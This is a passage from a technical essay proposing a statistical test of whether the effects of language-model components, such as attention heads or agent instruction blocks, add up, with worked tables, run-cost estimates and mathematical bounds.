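These results are more than a mathematical identity, because arbitrary outputs would not usually reduce to so few significant terms. But the method also helps keep that number small. Lou and colleagues split the output into two parts. They expand one in AND terms, which count when all the words in a set are present, and the other in OR terms, which count when at least one is. For ten words, this gives 2,047 coefficients to fit 1,024 outputs, so many exact solutions exist. *Mathematical Principles and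 Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), which also finds few significant terms, describes an objective designed to encourage sparsity.

The choice of terms can greatly change how many are needed. If any one of ten words is enough to produce an answer, a single OR term describes the behavior. The Möbius expansion, which has only AND terms, needs 1,023 of them, one for each nonempty set of the words, each with a value of 1 or −1.

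A stricter test would fit the terms to some of the masked prompts and predict the rest. The numbers shouldn't be assumed to hold for attention heads, because these experiments masked words, not components of the network.

### A three-way term in a study of agents

An experiment in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows most clearly the problem with concluding much from a single term. The parts were five blocks of instructions for an AI agent, covering planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu ran Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of the blocks on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

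Eight of the combinations give the terms for tools, reasoning and reflection:

| Instructions included | F1 | Term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.237 |
| Reasoning | 0.099 | 0.052 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | −0.119 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.054 | −0.048 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.174 |

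Liu reports the last term as 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352, so the true value could be almost zero or twice the estimate. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same term was about 0.01. Liu calls the finding exploratory. That seems right, particularly because it was the largest interaction in the data and five components have ten possible triples.

Further runs in the same study suggest that the three-way term is smaller. This term is the interaction between reasoning and reflection with tools (0.126) minus their interaction without tools (−0.048). Liu reran the four combinations that include tools, using ten random seeds, and the average scores give an interaction of only 0.045. If the figure without tools stayed the same, the three-way term would fall to about 0.09.

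Liu also fitted a plain sum to all 32 scores. It explained 91.6% of the variance and predicted left-out combinations better than a model with pair terms (87.2% against 74.8%). Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive, but tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variance, partly because the instructions for submitting an answer were in the tool block. The other four contributions explain only about two fifths of what remains. With only one run of each combination, it is hard to tell how much of the rest is interaction and how much is noise.

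### Merging components into modules

Components that interact may form a module whose total contribution adds to those of other modules. In the example where A and C together add an extra 2, treating A and C as one module with four states restores the sum. For modules to add, there must be a scale on which every term of the Möbius expansion that includes components from two different modules is zero.

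There is little direct evidence on how interactions between attention heads are arranged. *ProxySPEX* (2025) treated the heads in Llama-3.1-8B as the parts and examined three groups of layers while Llama answered history questions. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted model's variation in the deeper layers, and the increase was greatest for interactions between heads in the same layer.

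That makes heads in the same late layer natural candidates for a module, but I would be cautious about the reason. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so any interaction between them arises later, in the MLPs, the normalization or the conversion to a score. Little computation follows the last few layers, and the choice of scale could matter a great deal there. The study also doesn't show that the contributions of heads in different modules add.

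Showing that would require varying at least two modules together, each with three or more states. If one module can only be on or off, any sorted table passes, however strongly the modules interact. Two modules of two heads each give a four-by-four table, with 16 tests of double cancellation and further conditions for the linear program to check. The same grouping should then pass on new prompts.

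The obvious objection is that enough merging makes any network additive. This is correct. With ten on/off components, the number of unknown contributions grows as the modules get larger:

| Grouping | Unknown contributions |
|---|---|
| Ten single components | 10 |
| Five modules of two | 15 |
| Two modules of five | 62 |
| One module of ten | 1,023 |

The last row explains nothing because it can fit any 1,024 outputs perfectly. Searching for a good grouping creates a similar but less obvious problem, since ten components can be paired off in 945 ways and one of them may pass by chance.

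So a claim about modules needs a grouping fixed in advance, perhaps from the network's weights or a separate set of prompts, and that grouping should do better than random groupings of the same sizes. Even then, the sum assigns a contribution to each module without determining how to divide it among the module's heads. For the primary and backup name movers, whose joint removal did more than twice the damage of the separate removals, a joint contribution may be all that anyone can establish.

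## How to run the test on a language model

No published study seems to have run the whole test on a network's components, so the procedure here is a proposal. However, researchers have carried out many of its steps separately.

### Choices to make before the first run

The log-odds of one fixed pair of answers are a sensible default measure of behavior. Saving all the logits at the answer position adds little overhead and lets the experimenter rebuild the table for a different pair of answers without rerunning the model. The experimenter should choose the components on one set of prompts and fill in the table on another. If both steps used the same prompts, two heads that looked redundant by chance when the components were chosen would look redundant again in the test.

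Each component or group needs at least three strengths, and four are much better value. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, used linear programming to count how many sorted tables of various sizes have an additive representation:

| Strengths of the two components | Runs per prompt | Sorted tables | Additive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
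| 3 and 4 | 12 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 3 and 6 | 18 | 87,516 | 23,580 | 27% |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |

Most sorted tables pass the test with three strengths per component, but most fail it with four, which takes seven more runs. If only one component can sensibly take more than three strengths, adding intermediate strengths for that component still helps.

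To put a head at half strength, the experimenter multiplies its output by 0.5 before the output matrix mixes the heads. Every head in a group gets the same multiplier. If "off" means replacing a head's output with one from another prompt, the experimenter should use the same replacement for that head in every cell, as Gong and colleagues did when they compared a head's effect in two states of the network. Their ranking of backup heads held up under four kinds of replacement. That doesn't guarantee that the cells of a table would keep their order, so it is worth making a second table with another replacement to check.

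In the main test, the experimenter should let the other components respond freely, and use clamped runs only to find the cause of a failure. Before relying on clamping code, the experimenter should replay the recorded values in an otherwise intact run and check that the logits match the originals. Gong and colleagues did this for normalization and recovered the original logits to within 0.001.

### How many runs it takes

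Two groups at five strengths each need 25 runs per prompt, and ten on/off components need 1,024. These are the totals for 96 prompts, with rough times on a single GPU worked out from the speeds that Gong and colleagues report for their own ablations:

| Design | Runs per prompt | Runs for 96 prompts | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, three strengths | 9 | 864 | under 1 second | 3 seconds |
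| Two groups, five strengths | 25 | 2,400 | 1 second | 9 seconds |
| Ten on/off components | 1,024 | 98,304 | 40 seconds | 6 minutes |

Longer prompts would take longer, but computing time is clearly not what has kept people from running the test.

### From outputs to a verdict

The analysis then has four steps:

1. Set a margin below which two outputs count as tied.
2. Check independence in both directions, by comparing every pair of rows across the columns and every pair of columns across the rows.
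3. Check double cancellation in every three-by-three subtable.
4. Run the linear program on the whole table.

Ten on/off components skip the third step, unless the experimenter groups them.

On a single prompt the logits are nearly exact, so the margin should be the smallest difference that matters. With a margin of 0.05, for example, changes of up to about 5% in the odds count as negligible. For an average over prompts, the margin also has to cover sampling error, measured by the standard error of the difference between the two cells, calculated prompt by prompt. The variation of about 0.1 between Gong and colleagues' samples of prompts overstates this error, because both cells use the same prompts and share much of the variation. If the outputs are sampled answers instead of logits, a Bayesian test like those in Heck and Davis-Stober's software is better than a fixed margin.

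"Tied" should mean that the order of two outputs is undecided, not that they are equal. With a margin of 0.03, outputs of 2.25 and 2.27 are tied, and so are 2.27 and 2.29, but 2.25 and 2.29 are not. Writing the two ties as equations would contradict the third comparison even if the components added perfectly. So the experimenter should leave tied pairs out of the linear program and include every pair that differs by more than the margin. Comparing only neighbors in the ranking is no longer enough, because many neighbors will be tied.

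Mallows and Vanderbei's version of the program keeps every level's number between 0 and 1 and finds the largest ε such that each higher-ranking cell's sum exceeds the lower-ranking cell's by at least ε. If this ε is positive, an additive representation exists.

The third step, checking double cancellation, finds most failures by itself. Of the 17,364 sorted four-by-four tables with no additive representation, 16,432 violate double cancellation. The linear program is needed to detect the other 932.

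### A table that passes

Suppose we set the primary and backup name-mover heads separately to zero, half or full strength. The four corners of this table are the log-odds that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. We invented the other five values for illustration.

| Log-odds of the right name | Backups at 0 | Backups at half | Backups at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary heads at 0 | 1.27 | 1.95 | 2.29 |
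| Primary heads at half | 1.90 | 2.25 | 2.44 |
| Primary heads at full | 2.27 | 2.43 | 2.57 |

The mixed difference of the corners is still −0.72, so the groups' effects are far from additive in logits. For now, we treat the order of the nine values as exact.

The values rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. In the three trade-offs, the backups' side always wins:

- Lower: backups at half beat primary heads at half, 1.95 to 1.90, with the other group at zero.
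- Upper: backups at full with primary heads at half beat the reverse, 2.44 to 2.43.
- Whole: backups at full beat primary heads at full, 2.29 to 2.27, with the other group at zero.

The first two results require the third, so double cancellation holds as well, and an additive representation exists. One solution gives the primary heads 0, 1 and 2.5 at their three strengths and the backups 0, 1.2 and 3:

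| Sum | Backups at 0 | Backups at half | Backups at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary heads at 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Primary heads at half | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Primary heads at full | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

These sums have the same order as the log-odds. Mallows and Vanderbei's version of the program gives a different solution, with ε = 1/8. The primary heads get 0, 2 and 6 in units of ε, and the backups get 0, 3 and 8. In every solution, the backups' full range is larger than the primary heads' but less than twice as large.

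Every solution also assigns a smaller contribution to raising the primary heads from zero to half strength than to raising them from half to full. This is odd, because with the backups off, the first step adds 0.63 logits and the second only 0.37. The conclusion depends partly on 2.27 being higher than 2.25, so an experimenter would need to be very sure of those two cells before publishing it.

### Whether the rescaling means anything

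To turn these log-odds into sums, we have to stretch the top of the range a lot. The first unit of the sum corresponds to 0.63 logits, while the last 1.5 units correspond to only 0.13 logits in total.

One possible explanation is that each group closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between the log-odds and some maximum. To fit the four measured corners, the maximum would have to be 2.69. The primary heads would then close 71% of the gap and the backups 72%, in either order. The rescaling −log(2.69 − y), where y is the log-odds, makes the two groups' contributions add on the four corners, apart from rounding. The same kind of curve worked for the two nearly redundant components.

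I doubt this ceiling is a real feature of the network. The four corners of the table aren't evidence for it, because some ceiling fits any two-by-two table with two helpful groups and a negative mixed difference. Nothing in the architecture caps the log-odds near 2.69, and normalization explains little of the backups' response.

The curve can also be tested directly on other parts of the network, where it should work too if it describes how the network turns contributions into log-odds. The drops in log-odds from removing each of the eight backup heads separately sum to 0.37. If each head accounts for an equal share, about 0.046, the curve predicts a drop of 1.57 from removing all eight together, but the measured drop is 0.30. So the curve that makes the two groups additive makes the heads within one of them far from additive, although they are close to additive in plain logits.

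Taking the logarithm of the odds is different because there is a reason to use it that doesn't depend on the parts being tested. If a rescaling was found by fitting, it is natural to require that the same curve also work, unchanged, for a third group on the same prompts. The curve for the name movers seems to describe only how these two groups substitute for each other.

### Changing one entry

Now lower the top right entry from 2.29 to 2.26. The rows and columns still rise, so independence still holds, but the linear program finds no solution. It returns three comparisons:

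| Higher output | Lower output | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 0, backups half (1.95) | Primary half, backups 0 (1.90) | 0.05 |
| Primary half, backups full (2.44) | Primary full, backups half (2.43) | 0.01 |
| Primary full, backups 0 (2.27) | Primary 0, backups full (2.26) | 0.01 |

Each strength of each group appears once on the left and once on the right, so the list is balanced and no monotone rescaling can make the table additive.

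The mixed difference of the corners has hardly changed, from −0.72 to −0.69, and it is slightly closer to zero in the table that fails.

If the experimenter sets a margin that counts gaps of 0.01 or less as ties, two of the three comparisons drop out and the contradiction disappears. But the upper trade-off in the original table also has a gap of 0.01, so that table could no longer fail double cancellation, and passing would not be evidence of additivity. An experimenter should therefore report how many tests were decidable at the chosen margin and how many of those failed.

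### Two baselines

To judge whether a count of violations is high, we can compare it with the counts in random tables of the same size, sorted so that they satisfy independence. Shuffling the real table's entries without sorting them makes the comparison too easy to pass, because hardly any shuffled table satisfies independence. If double cancellation fails as often in the real table as in the sorted random ones, the components show no more sign of adding than any two components that both help.

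For ten on/off components, the experimenter could fit the best sum and then shuffle the leftover errors among the 1,024 combinations. Shuffling keeps the interactions the same size but destroys their pattern. If a rescaling removes much more of the real interaction than of the shuffled interaction, the real interaction has the structure that a shared curve would produce.

The second baseline measures how often noise alone would produce failures. As in the bootstrap for Domingue's check, the experimenter repeats the analysis on many simulated additive tables, here built to resemble the real one. Suppose the order in the original worked table is correct, and each cell has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. Double cancellation would then fail in about 16% of repetitions, so one failure like the altered table's would be weak evidence against a sum. The experimenter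 can skip this baseline for exact logits on one prompt.

### Predicting combinations that played no part in the fit

To find a usable rescaling, the experimenter can fit the contributions and a simple monotone curve together, as geneticists do, while holding out some of the combinations. A five-by-five table has 25 cells, and the fit has ten parameters (eight contributions and two for the curve), so the experimenter can hold out five or more cells.

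In the worked table, the first row, the first column and the intact cell are enough to determine every number in the ceiling model. That leaves three cells to predict. The plain sum uses only the first row and column:

| Held-out cell | Value in the table | Plain sum of log-odds | Sum with the ceiling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at half | 2.25 | 2.58 | 2.28 |
| Primary half, backups full | 2.44 | 2.92 | 2.47 |
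| Primary full, backups half | 2.43 | 2.95 | 2.47 |

The curve's errors are at most 0.04, against 0.33 to 0.52 for the plain sum. All three values are invented, so these errors only illustrate the calculation. A model can predict values accurately and still get their order wrong. The ceiling model puts two close pairs of cells in the wrong order, while the sums that order every pair correctly require a bumpier curve.

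Held-out combinations should include extreme ones. In *Model Hypnosis*, the fitted sums often predicted the log-odds accurately for the combinations they ranked as most extreme, even when those log-odds fell well outside the range of the random prompts. By choosing a list of animals from the hundred highest-ranked or the hundred lowest-ranked, the researchers could make Qwen2.5-14B answer 7 with probability 0.993, or 5 with the same probability. For attention heads, the equivalent would be to fit the sum on combinations with few heads off and predict those with many off, where the effect of backup heads would appear.

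When the full table is too large to run, a carefully chosen sample may be enough. *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016) gives a method for functions known to be close to some sum. The method finds a nearby sum using a number of runs proportional to the number of components, n, while the full table needs 2ⁿ runs. The runs come in pairs. In most pairs, half of the components are on in the first run and the rest are on in the second, with a different split for each pair. Every run then gives information about every component, so individual errors partly average out.

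The method suits a small circuit better than a whole model, because switching off half of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads might leave no behavior to measure. It also assumes that a sum of the parts' contributions approximates the network's behavior, so the experimenter still needs separate runs to check the predictions.

### Reporting how badly a table fails

The word "fails" describes both the altered table, where one cell is a few hundredths of a logit too low, and the reversal that Dahiya and Blondin found during training. Three figures would distinguish such cases.

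The first is the share of decidable tests that fail, reported alongside the shares for the two baselines. For the altered table this share is 100%, but that comes from a single test. The share is more informative in a five-by-five table, which has 100 tests.

The second is the size of the violation, measured by the smallest gap in the contradiction, because an error that large in one comparison would undo it. The smallest gap is 0.01 for the altered table and 0.95 for the training reversal. If a table contains several contradictions, the figure to report is the largest of their smallest gaps, since that contradiction is the hardest to attribute to error.

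The third is the loss of predictive accuracy. The experimenter splits the prompts in half and fits the rescaled sum to the average table from one half. The experimenter then predicts each cell of the other half's average table twice, once from the fitted sum and once from the same cell of the first table. Using the first table directly requires no assumption about how the components combine, so the extra error of the fitted sum is the accuracy lost by assuming that they add. In the altered table, moving the two closest cells by slightly more than 0.005 logits each would restore an additive order, so the loss would be negligible.

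These figures can disagree. The original table has no violations, but a plain sum of log-odds misses its intact cell by 0.72. The altered table has a violation but is no harder to predict. The experimenter should therefore also report the error of the plain sum, particularly if the contributions will be read in logits.

### The objection that every real network fails

One could fairly object that running the exact test is uninformative because its result is known in advance. The components of a trained network nearly always affect each other a little, logits are precise enough to reveal this, and a single measurement that contradicts a sum is enough to rule it out.

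I think this is right for large tables read exactly. I would be surprised if a table of 1,024 outputs from a real network passed with no margin. Most sorted three-by-three tables do pass, however. The more thorough the test, the more its pass-or-fail result reflects the precision of the measurements.

What survives the objection is the graded question of how close the outputs are to a sum, and here mathematicians have shown that small local departures can't build up without limit. Let L(S) be the loss in log-odds from removing the set of components S. Suppose that for any two sets A and B with no members in common,

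|L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B together)| ≤ Δ.

Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that some exact sum then differs from L(S) by at most a constant times Δ for every S, and that the same constant works for any number of components. Ho and Kania (2026), in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, lowered the proven upper bound on the smallest such constant from 38.8 to about 18.71. That constant is known to be at least 3.

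A simpler bound works better for small experiments. The sum of the losses from removing n components one at a time differs from the loss from removing them together by at most (n − 1)Δ, because each component after the first adds an error of at most Δ. With ten components, this bound is 9Δ, compared with the theorem's 18.71Δ. The theorem gives a tighter bound once there are at least 20 components. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it lowers the bound from 143Δ to 18.71Δ.

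A bound in the other direction is often more useful. Feige and colleagues show that if some sum, with a constant allowed, comes within D of every output, no mixed difference can exceed 4D in absolute value. The name movers' mixed difference is −0.72, so every sum misses at least one of the four corners by 0.18 logits or more. This shows that additivity fails on the log-odds scale, without the need for an exact test.

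With ten components, the same 1,024 runs contain 28,501 pairs of non-overlapping groups, and a computer can find the largest departure from additivity among them directly. Δ could easily be 0.02 or 2, so the result of this version of the test can't be known in advance. The result depends on the scale, so the experimenter should calculate Δ for both the log-odds and any rescaled output, each time as a share of the full range.

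A graded answer requires the experimenter to decide how much departure from additivity is too much. An experimenter who chooses this margin after seeing the table can make almost any network pass. The experimenter should fix the margin beforehand, based on the size of the differences that the contributions will be used to predict, and publish the results at several other margins. For example, if the contributions are meant to show which of two ablations does more damage, a contradiction with a smallest gap of 0.01 logits hardly matters when the ablations' effects differ by 0.5 logits, but it does matter when they differ by 0.02.
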